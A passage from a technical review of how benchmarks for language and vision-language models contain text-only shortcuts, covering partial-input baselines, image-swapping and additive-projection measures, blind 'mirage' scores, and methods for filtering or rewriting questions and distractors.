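A low blind score is not proof of a clean dataset. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this with a version of SNLI that contained code words. They added one of three code words to each premise, here A, C or E, and one of three others to each hypothesis, here B, D or F. The combination gives the label:

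| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so it is useless to a classifier that receives only one of the sentences. But a model that receives both sentences can label every item correctly from the code words alone.

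Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis was 70.1% accurate. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of its earlier errors. With the noun "camera", for instance, it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. Similar training examples described children smiling at a camera.

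Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra noun seems useless to people. That is true of "camera", but less true of "train" in another of their examples, where the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. The full premise mentions a toy train, so the noun is part of the real evidence. Some of the 4.5-point gain may therefore come from legitimate clues.

Blind baselines also cannot measure shortcuts in visual question answering that use both the image and the question. Most of the rules that Dancette and colleagues found are of this kind, including the racket rule for "tennis". Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their own test has this limit, and add that a small gain is only a lower bound, since a stronger language model might learn more.

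Benchmark makers still use partial-input checks for quality control. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz et al., 2026) presents 2,366 hand-written questions about Polish culture and language, each with a picture. While building the set, the team gave models the picture and the answer options without the question. If the models chose correctly more than about 60% of the time, annotators reviewed the item and often replaced weak distractors or added options. The team also rewrote or removed questions that models could answer without the picture.

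Kołos and colleagues conclude that models cannot solve the benchmark from textual expectations or answer options alone. Their checks support that conclusion for the models they prompted, but do not rule out patterns that a model could learn by training on similar questions, or rules that combine a word in the question with an object in the picture.

### From words to model behaviour

Gardner and colleagues also tested whether a model had learned to associate the skewed words in its training data with particular labels. They gave ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, trained on SNLI, a single word as either the premise or the hypothesis and left the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The average probability the model gave the label was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction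 and 7.9 for neutral.

ALBERT had evidently learned the associations. But as Gardner and colleagues point out, one-word inputs are very unlike real ones. A model may respond to "nobody" on its own but give it little weight when the input also includes a full premise. Testing whether a model relies on a clue requires complete inputs in which only one part changes.

### Removing or swapping the image

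The simplest way to test whether a model uses the image is to withhold it and measure the drop in accuracy, called the vision-blind gap. But some of that drop may occur because a missing or blank image may be unlike anything the model received in training. Conversely, a model may rely on the wording of the question only because it has no other information.

Swapping avoids the blank picture by giving the model the image from another item. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, turned this into a measure:

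Perceptual Score = (accuracy with the correct image − accuracy with a random image) / Z

The Perceptual Score measures how much accuracy a model loses when each image is replaced with a random one. The result is averaged over five replacement images per item and then normalised in one of two ways. Task normalisation divides the loss by 1 minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, and model normalisation divides it by the model's own accuracy with the correct images. LXMERT, a vision-language model from 2019, scored 69.0% on VQA v2 with the correct images and 36.5% with random ones. The difference of 32.5 points gives a Perceptual Score of about 47% with either normalisation.

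The results varied greatly by type of question. The table gives LXMERT's accuracy in percent.

| Questions | Correct image | Random image | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 85.3 | 64.6 | 49.5 |
| Number | 52.7 | 14.6 | 19.0 |
| Other | 60.9 | 16.8 | 3.5 |

On yes/no questions, LXMERT scored 35.8 points higher than always giving the most common answer, and it lost 20.7 of those points with random images. Gat and colleagues' conclusion that models mostly ignore the image on these questions is therefore too strong for LXMERT. On VQA v2, LXMERT was the most accurate of their four models and also lost the most accuracy when they swapped the images, although they report that newer, more accurate models use images less than their predecessors.

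The evidence is much better for CSS on VQA-CP, a version of VQA in which the usual answers differ between the training and test sets. CSS creates extra training examples by masking objects in pictures or words in questions. A model trained with CSS scored 83.1% on yes/no questions with the correct images and 82.5% with random ones. For questions beginning with "has", the original training answers were all "no", while most test answers were "yes". The extra examples made the two answers equally common in training, and the model then answered "yes" to every such question in the test set.

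Gat and colleagues suspected that CSS succeeded because of this change in the answers. To test this, they trained an older method on the samples from CSS but left the pictures and questions unaltered. It scored 57.5% overall, compared with 57.9% for CSS, so masking objects and words had added almost nothing.

A low Perceptual Score can also help reveal an unknown artifact. In SocialIQ, a model receives a video, a question and a proposed answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. Swapping the videos reduced one model's accuracy only from 67.4% to 64.4%. A classifier trained on the answers alone scored 68.7%. Correct answers tended to be positive, as in "The boy feels excited", and incorrect ones negative. An off-the-shelf sentiment classifier scored 66.7% without training on SocialIQ.

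Random swaps have a weakness when labels are unbalanced. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that replacement images with the same label as the original and those with a different label have opposing effects, which the average hides. In the invented set of 100 horse pictures, 90 show riding. A model that uses only the picture and is always right would have an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% after swapping, because a random replacement has the same label as the original 90% of the time for riding pictures and 10% of the time for the others. Although the model relies completely on the picture, its Perceptual Score is 18% with model normalisation and 180% with task normalisation.

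A high Perceptual Score also does not show which part of the image the model used. A model that recognises skiing by the snow would lose accuracy if its images were changed, and so would one that recognises the skier's movements.

### Combining text and image

A model can use both inputs without using one to interpret the other. It might calculate one set of scores from the text and another from the image, and add them up. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, introduced EMAP, or empirical multimodally-additive projection, to measure how much accuracy a model keeps under that restriction. For N items with texts t and images v, EMAP replaces the model's score f(tᵢ, vᵢ) for item i with

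f̂(tᵢ, vᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ f(tᵢ, vⱼ) + (1/N) Σⱼ f(tⱼ, vᵢ) − (1/N²) Σⱼ Σₖ f(tⱼ, vₖ)

The first term is the average score for this text over all the images, and the second is the average for this image over all the texts. The third subtracts the overall average, which the first two terms would otherwise count twice. Hessel and Lee proved that no other sum of a text score and an image score comes closer to the model's own scores, measured by squared error over all N² pairs.

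For example, a model might be asked "Is this a cat?" and "Is this a dog?" about one photograph of each animal. If its score for "yes" is +1 when the question matches the photograph and −1 when it doesn't, the average score is zero for each question, for each photograph and overall. EMAP therefore gives zero for all four combinations, which removes the distinction between "yes" and "no". If the score instead depended only on the photograph, with +1 for the cat and −1 for the dog, EMAP would leave it unchanged.

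On VQA v2, EMAP reduced LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%. On GQA, another set of questions about images, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 41.0%. Always giving the most common answer scored 23.4% on VQA v2 and 18.1% on GQA. LXMERT therefore combined text and image on both datasets, but a good part of its accuracy did not depend on doing so.

The results were different for seven tasks based on social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. On six of them, EMAP barely changed the best model's accuracy. On one of the sentiment tasks, the best model scored 80.9%, compared with 76.1% for a linear model that could only add up the two inputs. With EMAP, the best model still scored 80.7%, so little of its advantage came from interactions between text and image. It presumably made better use of each input separately.

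EMAP does not measure whether a model uses the image, because a model that ignored the text and relied entirely on the image would keep all its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy also does not mean that the model combined its inputs in the intended way. Feng and colleagues' code is purely an artifact, but a model that had learned the code words would fall to chance under EMAP, because each word's average is the same for all three labels.

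A small drop also doesn't show that a task needs no interaction. Hessel and Lee suggest that current models may need more data to learn how text and image interact, or may first need to process each input better. Computation is a practical limit, since N items require N² runs of the model. For 500 items, that is 250,000 runs, so Hessel and Lee used random samples of 500 items from larger test sets.

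### Models that override the clue

A model given the full input does not necessarily rely on the same clues that let a partial-input baseline score well. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tests whether it does, using SNLI and a related dataset. The RoBERTa model they trained, an improved version of BERT, scored 70% on SNLI with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences.

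They then selected items that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were likely to contain artifacts. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl walks an ox through a green field, so the label is contradiction. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the label is entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same answer for both premises.

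The table gives the accuracy of the full RoBERTa model on 300 rewritten SNLI items, 50 for each change of label.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

RoBERTa's accuracy averaged 73% on the rewritten SNLI items and about 75% on 300 items from the related dataset. Simple clues in the new premises do not explain this success, because a word-counting model that received both sentences scored only 16% on the rewritten SNLI items. These results support Srikanth and Rudinger's conclusion that a successful partial-input baseline is a reason to suspect that models ignore the rest of the input but does not prove it.

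The results are less reassuring about the influence of artifacts. Accuracy on the rewritten items was 18 points lower than on the ordinary test set, and only 42% when a neutral item became an entailment. Writers often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a detail, so the model may still treat it as neutral after the new premise confirms that detail. Some rewritten items may simply be harder, but Srikanth and Rudinger attribute a cluster of confident errors in the related dataset to strong artifacts.

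*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that writing the new premises by hand limited the scale of this test, which covered one model and two datasets. Its own experiments found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on partial-input clues, depending on the task and the data. A result for SNLI is therefore weak evidence about a visual benchmark, which needs the same kind of test with changed images.

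### Diagnosing individual questions

A benchmark's average score can hide large differences between its questions. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, sort individual questions by the evidence they need, using information about both the questions and the models. They argue that either kind of information is misleading alone. For example, a picture may clearly show the colour of a pavement, but the question's wording and options may make "gray" such a likely answer that models don't need the picture. Conversely, models that are bad at interpreting charts will fail a question about a graph whatever evidence it contains.

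Their method first estimates how the evidence for the answer is divided between text and image. It then fits a statistical model to the answers of many vision-language models under four conditions: with neither input, with the image only, with the text only and with both. If p₀, pᵥ, pₜ and pᵥₜ are the estimated probabilities of a correct answer in these conditions, the four scores for a question are

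- either input is enough: min(pᵥ, pₜ) − p₀
- mainly the image: pᵥ − max(pₜ, p₀)
- mainly the text: pₜ − max(pᵥ, p₀)
- both together: pᵥₜ − max(pᵥ, pₜ)

Hypothetical probabilities of 0.25, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.75 give scores of 0.05, −0.40, 0.40 and 0.05, so the question depends mainly on the text. Its full score of 75% would be weak evidence of how well models use the picture.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method's results with human labels for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. People labelled each question by whether they could answer it from the image alone, the text alone, either one alone, or only both together. Zhang and colleagues report that the method agreed with these labels better than methods that used only the content of the questions or only the models' answers. The labels show what evidence people need to answer a question, which can differ from what a model uses.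 For example, a person may need the photograph to answer a question about a pavement, while a model may answer "gray" from the text alone.

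## How much current models score without the image

Leading vision-language models can often answer a question about a picture they never received, and some describe the missing picture in detail. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, call such a description a mirage. Their team at Stanford University sent models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. When asked for a licence plate number, Gemini 3 Pro replied that the plate was from Texas and read BYR 3342. Every model they tested gave such confident answers more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt also told the models to rely on the visual evidence, most gave such answers 90–100% of the time.

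These rates count any answer that neither mentions the missing image nor expresses doubt, whether or not it is correct. Asadi and colleagues measured accuracy without the images on existing benchmarks.

### Six benchmarks with and without images

The tests covered six benchmarks and four models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. Three of the benchmarks are general. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU whose makers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve, while Video-MMMU and Video-MME consist of questions about videos. The other three are medical: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level questions).

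Each model answered the questions with the images and again without them. The prompt was the same both times, so it referred to an image even when none was provided. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

Asadi and colleagues call this percentage the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

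Guessing alone puts a mirage score well above zero, so a high score is less striking than it looks. If 100 questions have four options each and no clues in their text, a model that answers 80 correctly with the images will get about 25 right by guessing without them, for a mirage score of 31%. With yes/no questions, it would get about 50 right, for a score of 63%. The VQA-RAD questions in this study were all yes/no.

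Subtracting chance from both accuracies corrects for this:

corrected score = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance) × 100%

In both invented cases the corrected score is zero. Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without the image on three benchmarks, which is enough to calculate both scores. The table assumes chance levels of 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five options per question, and 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four. All values are percentages.

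| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |
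| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |

The correction lowers the average of these nine scores from 63% to 47%, which is still high for benchmarks that are supposed to require images.

The same figures contradict one of the study's main claims, that in every case a model's blind accuracy was higher than its gain from the images. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points. On all three benchmarks, it was the most accurate model with images and the least accurate without them. It may rely on images more than the other two models do, or it may have declined to answer more often without them.

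### Chest X-ray questions without the X-rays

Asadi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, to answer questions about chest X-rays. They used 100,000 public training questions from ReXVQA, a dataset of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays, and removed the images. On a held-out test set, the model beat all the much larger vision-language models in the comparison, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that referred to features of the X-rays it had never received.

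The small model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same dataset, which the radiologists had not, so this result does not mean that it is better at radiology. The result does show that ReXVQA's text contains strong clues to the answers, and that these clues carry over to new questions. Brown and colleagues' Test-set Stress-Test relies on the same logic. Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the result, because Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA.

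Asadi and colleagues did not identify the clues. They suspect hidden patterns in how benchmarks are put together, including patterns left by the language models that help write some of them. Part of the success may also come from real medical statistics. Some findings are much more common than others, and a model that has learned how common each one is can use that to guess without examining the X-ray.

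Gu (2025) reports similar problems in stress tests of leading models on medical benchmarks. The models could often guess the right answer without key inputs, but slight changes to a prompt could confuse them. They also produced convincing explanations with faulty reasoning. The tests covered six models and six benchmarks, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *The illusion of readiness* (2025). *Nature Medicine* published what appears to be the final version of the study in June 2026, as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. Clinicians helped assess what each benchmark measures and found wide variation, so similar scores on two medical benchmarks may reflect different abilities.

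### Telling the model to guess

The prompts in the main experiment did not reveal that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues repeated the blind test on three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, this time telling the model that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 of the 30 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

They suggest that a model which behaves as if it has an image uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when told to guess. They acknowledge that this is an inference from the scores. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.1 may reason less carefully when told to guess. The added sentence also conflicted with the rest of the prompt, which still asked for an answer based on the image, and this may have affected the scores. The experiment covered only one model.

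Whatever the cause, the drop matters to benchmark makers, who often ask a model to guess in order to find questions that can be answered without the image. That check may miss questions the same model would get right if the prompt didn't mention the missing image.

### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean, which anyone can apply to an existing benchmark:

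1. Each model in the comparison answers all the questions without images.
2. The testers remove every question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. As an optional extra, they train a text-only model on the removed questions and any training data, and also remove the questions that this model gets right.
4. All the models answer the remaining questions with images.

They applied it to three benchmarks without the optional step. The table gives accuracy with images, in percent, before and after filtering.

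| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

Only about a quarter of the questions survived. B-Clean removes lucky guesses as well as questions that models can answer from the text, so some of the discarded questions may have had no textual clues. If three models guess at random among five options, all three are wrong on (4/5)³ = 51% of the questions, so the filter would discard about half of a benchmark with no textual clues. With four options it would discard 58%. With ten models guessing among five options, it would discard 89%.

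B-Clean also lowers scores by design. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the images, so the model is wrong again whenever the image doesn't change its answer. Questions with an incorrect official answer are also likely to remain, since a model that reasons well will be marked wrong with or without the image. Asadi and colleagues warn that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

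Gemini 3 Pro stayed in first place on all three benchmarks, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 went from 8 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.1 points behind. The 1.1-point gap is only about five questions, so the evidence that GPT-5.1 lost its lead is stronger than the evidence that it now trails. On MedXpertQA-MM, the two models started only 0.4 points apart.

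In *MMGist*, a larger filtering project, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) examined 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Five of the cheaper models from different companies, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered each question eight times from the text alone. They were right 66.7% of the time on AI2D, a set of diagram questions, and 51.2% on MMMU, close to GPT-4o's earlier blind score. The filtering changed the rankings very little.

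Yuan and colleagues removed a question if the average text-only accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7%. Lucky guesses affect this filter much less than they affect B-Clean. If all 40 answers to a four-option question were independent random guesses, more than half would be correct for fewer than one question in a thousand. But a model often repeats the same guess, so the filter probably still removes some questions because of lucky guesses.

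They then removed questions that almost every model could answer with the image, as well as questions with errors or ambiguous wording. The remaining 7,262 questions make up the MMGist benchmark. Across 27 models, average scores were 20.3 points lower than on the full set, but the models ranked in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.98, where 1 is identical). The models ranged from small open-weight ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and differences that large are likely to remain after almost any filtering. Claude Haiku 4.5 still fell four places and GPT-5 three. Questions answerable without the image may therefore do little harm when comparing strong models with weak ones, but more when comparing models with similar scores.

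### GPT-6 Astra on newly written questions

A blind score can also be very low. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 522 new questions about what people infer at a glance from a picture or video, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. The models wrote their own answers, and an answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion written for that question. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, did best with 53.6%, compared with 93.1% for people. Without the pictures and videos it scored 6.6%, so its mirage score would be about 12%.

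Part of the difference from the Stanford results comes from the instructions. In the blind run, Guo and colleagues told Astra not to guess and to say so if it lacked information. The Stanford prompts implied that an image was present and, in the multiple-choice tests, required the model to pick an option. Astra might have scored more than 6.6% with those prompts.

Astra's few correct answers without the image look largely like luck. It attempted each question three times and got 67 right at least once, but only four right every time. Many of the 67 had two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of a boat or behind it. If all 67 had been coin flips, about one in seven, or nearly ten, would have been right all three times.

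At least one success came from the wording of the question. Astra was asked what had created "the muddy channel that the rescue workers are clearing", which suggests a flood or mudslide even without the image. It named one of these and cited uprooted trees and exposed roots, which it had made up, as evidence.

The 47-point gap is good evidence that Astra uses pictures and videos when a question requires them, even if the instruction not to guess accounts for some of the gap. It does not show that Astra uses the image on older benchmarks, where the text alone may be enough to answer the question.

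The result suggests that a benchmark can be designed so that even a strong model gets very little help from the text alone. Free-form answers remove the clues models get from comparing options and make lucky guesses rarer. New questions make leaked answers unlikely, although Guo and colleagues note that models may have seen some of the pictures and videos before. Reviewers also rejected about 85% of the drafted questions, mostly because the answer was directly visible or people disagreed about it. Because the benchmark combined all these choices, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

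### Four sources of blind success

A model can answer correctly without the image for four main reasons, and a single blind score mixes them together.

| Source | Example | A test that helps to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator habits | One answer is right unusually often for a certain kind of question | Train a text-only model on some of the questions and test it on others |
| World knowledge | The model knows the capital of Wyoming and does not need the map | Ask people or models that have never seen the benchmark to answer from the text |
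| Leaked items | The question and its answer were in the training data | Write new questions in the same way and compare the scores |
| Chance | The model picks the right option by luck | Repeat each question with the options in a different order |

Chance is the easiest to estimate. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions, for whatever reason, and guesses at random among m options on the rest. Its blind score b is then k + (1 − k)/m, which gives

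k = (b − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% on MMMU-Pro without the images. With four options per question, this suggests it could answer about 31% of the questions without guessing. Lucky guesses account for the other 17 points, more than a third of its correct answers. This estimate is rough because a model can often rule out one or two options even when it can't work out the answer.

The remaining 31% could come from any of the other three sources, which the main Stanford experiment cannot separate. A smaller Stanford test suggests exposure during training, because Gemini 3 Pro became more accurate on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. The model may have remembered particular questions or learned how questions in that benchmark usually work. The prompts in the main experiment also named the benchmarks, so its blind scores include any help this gave.

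The chest X-ray experiment comes closer to isolating patterns in the dataset, since it makes leaks unlikely and the model scored far too well for luck. It still cannot separate the question writers' habits from how common each finding actually is. MMGist's repeated answers reduce the role of chance, but Yuan and colleagues do not measure how much of the text-only accuracy comes from clues in the wording and how much comes from knowledge. The new questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* largely rule out leaked answers, and the repeated attempts expose lucky guesses.

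The question-sorting method of Zhang and colleagues agreed with human labels on 61% of the questions, compared with 25% for random labels and 42% for a simple rule based on the models' raw accuracy. The method estimates whether the text is enough to answer a question, but not why, which the human labels could help explain. If people can answer from the text alone, ordinary knowledge is a likely explanation. A leak or an artifact becomes more likely if only the models can, though they may know more than the people who labelled the questions.

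### Does the model imagine a picture?

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) divide blind answers differently, by what happens inside the model. They propose that a model sometimes answers directly from the text and sometimes forms an internal representation of a nonexistent picture, then answers from that. If so, cleaning up a benchmark's text would reduce only the first kind of answer.

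Ben-Levi and colleagues studied two open-weight models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct. An answer given with the image counted as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. It counted as normal if the model's output without the image stated that the image was needed. They then trained probes to tell these two kinds of answer apart from the model's internal activity when it had the image. The researchers used pairs of answers to reworded versions of the same question about the same image, to keep the probes from relying on the topic.

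For Qwen, simple probes on one part of the network were right 72% of the time on VQA-RAD but about 57% on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, where 50% is chance. A classifier that used only the words of the answers scored 59%, 55% and 45%, respectively. Probes that compared the model's activity with and without the image scored much higher, up to 96% on VQA-RAD. That figure is less impressive than it seems because the labels also came from comparing the model's answers with and without the image.

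To measure how much the text helps, Ben-Levi and colleagues introduced the Prior Harnessing Index (PHI):

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

The second term is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer when it receives only a generic question. A PHI of zero means the real question text does not help. Ovis averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, the text of an MMMU-Pro question makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable, while the text of a VQA-RAD question makes it about a third less probable.

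Ben-Levi and colleagues take this as a sign that imagined pictures are more common on VQA-RAD, where the text offers little help. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not test whether changing the internal activity would change the answers. The mirage-like label is also imperfect, since a model may use the image properly and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it.

PHI does not distinguish between the four reasons a model can answer correctly without the image either. A memorized test question, a fact about the world and carelessly chosen wrong options can all raise the probability of the correct answer.

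## Reducing artifacts in data and reliance on them in training

Better instructions can prevent some artifacts, as COPA's rules for brief options may have done. *WaymoQA* (2025), a set of questions about driving scenes, also set rules for its distractors. Each had to stay on the topic of the question and resemble the correct answer, so that the text alone would not be enough to answer the question. *WaymoQA* revised these rules until existing models scored roughly 30–70%.

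Annotators cannot avoid habits they do not notice, so most remedies come after annotation. Dataset makers add pictures, replace distractors or delete questions. If artifacts remain, developers can try to train a model that does not rely on them.

### Pairing each question with two pictures

VQA v2 adds images to the first VQA dataset to reduce the skew in its answers. Goyal and colleagues showed crowdworkers a question, its answer and the 24 images most similar to the original image. The workers chose an image for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For example, the new image for "What is the woman doing?" had to show a woman. Ten other people then answered the question for the new image.

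A model that receives only the question must give the same answer for both pictures, so if the correct answers differ, it can get at most one right. The table shows how this affected the scores, in percent, of a question-only network and of MCB, the 2016 competition winner, which also received the picture.

| Training data | Test data | Question only | MCB | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.2 | 60.4 | 12.2 |
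| Original | Balanced | 41.4 | 54.2 | 12.8 |
| Balanced, about the original size | Balanced | 41.5 | 56.1 | 14.6 |
| Balanced, full size | Balanced | 43.0 | 59.1 | 16.1 |

When Goyal and colleagues changed only the test data, MCB lost about as many points as the question-only network, as one would expect if MCB had relied on the same clues. Training on balanced data then helped MCB more than the question-only network, even with a similar number of examples. Most of that improvement came from yes/no and number questions, where the original skews were strong.

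The pairs also show whether a model responds to a change of picture. Training on the balanced data instead of the original data made another model, HieCoAtt, more sensitive to the picture, but it still gave the same answer to both pictures in 49.4% of pairs, down from 59.9%. It answered both correctly in only 17.7% of pairs, up from 13.5%.

The balancing was incomplete. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable picture among the 24. Sometimes the object was too small for the similar images to include it, and sometimes the alternative was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the most common answer for the new picture was the same as for the original picture. Pairing also does little about rules that combine words with objects, such as the racket rule for "tennis", which Dancette and colleagues found in VQA v2.

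### Replacing distractors that are too easy

Dataset makers can keep a multiple-choice question and replace its wrong options. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) did this in *SWAG* for 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. The questions contain only text, taken from pairs of consecutive video captions. A model receives the first caption and the start of the second, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and chooses among four endings.

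The correct ending usually comes from the real second caption. For the wrong ones, a language model generated 1,023 candidates per question, and a procedure called adversarial filtering selected the hardest:

1. Split the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a classifier on the first part to distinguish real endings from generated ones.
3. In the second part, replace generated endings that the classifier easily recognises with candidates that it finds harder.
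4. Repeat with a new random split until the classifier stops getting worse.

The classifier combined four simple networks that used only features of style, such as length and common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. Crowdworkers then checked the endings, because a generated ending that a classifier fails to detect may also be a reasonable continuation. People scored 88% on the finished dataset, while the best model at the time scored about 59%.

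BERT, released soon afterwards, scored 86.7%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, found that BERT still scored 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the endings alone, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words within each ending. It had evidently learned to recognise machine-written text, largely from the choice of words.

The filter missed these traces because it was much weaker than BERT, but a stronger filter would not have been enough. When Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy on endings generated the way SWAG's were never fell below about 75%. Filtering can only choose among the available candidates, and an old language model whose writing BERT could recognise had generated all of them. When GPT, a newer model, generated the endings, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

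HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the endings and BERT to filter them. It kept some video captions and added passages from how-to articles on WikiHow. Human checks were essential for the video captions because some of the generated endings were plausible. People initially chose the right ending only 60% of the time, but reached 94% after workers helped replace those endings. On the finished set of 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%.

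Zellers and colleagues estimated that reaching human level just by training larger models would take about a billion hours on a single graphics processor. They expected better algorithms to reduce that, and progress was much faster than the estimate. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) cites a 2021 model that scored 93%.

A high score on HellaSwag may still reflect clues in the endings. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) replaced the activity label and the context with filler text, and models often chose the same endings, including many of the same wrong ones. The paper ruled out leaked test items as the main cause because memorised answers would explain only the correct choices. Some endings may sound more plausible than others whatever comes before them.

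### Using real answers as distractors

*Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (Kulgod, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoids generated distractors altogether. The study started with ten-second clips showing traffic from above, each labeled with what one vehicle or other road user did, such as changing lanes. Gemini 2.5 turned the label into a sentence, which became the correct option, and wrote three distractors.

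A manual check of some questions found no obvious giveaways, such as differences in length. Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. Kulgod and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on the questions and tested it with the video blanked out. The model still scored 91.9%, or 66.9 points above chance, on questions that did not offer "agent not visible" as an option.

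They then replaced each distractor with the correct answer from a clip with a different label, changing the identifier to refer to the right road user. Every option was now a sentence that had been correct for some clip. The model trained on these questions scored 27.9% without the video, only 2.9 points above chance.

Its overall accuracy with the video also fell, from 93.8% to 75.7%, so the first score had apparently depended heavily on the wording of the options. When Kulgod and colleagues also trained the parts of the model that process the video, accuracy rose to 88.1%, while the blind score stayed at 29.5%. The model could therefore learn to answer the cleaner questions, but it had to get better at interpreting these unusual overhead views.

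Using correct answers to other questions as distractors does not always prevent artifacts. VCR did this, but its correct options repeated words from their own questions much more often than the distractors did. The driving questions are all about what a road user did, so any answer fits any question once the identifier matches. The method also needs labels that show which borrowed answers are wrong. Kulgod and colleagues tested it with one small model trained on one task, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to more varied questions.

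### Filtering out predictable items

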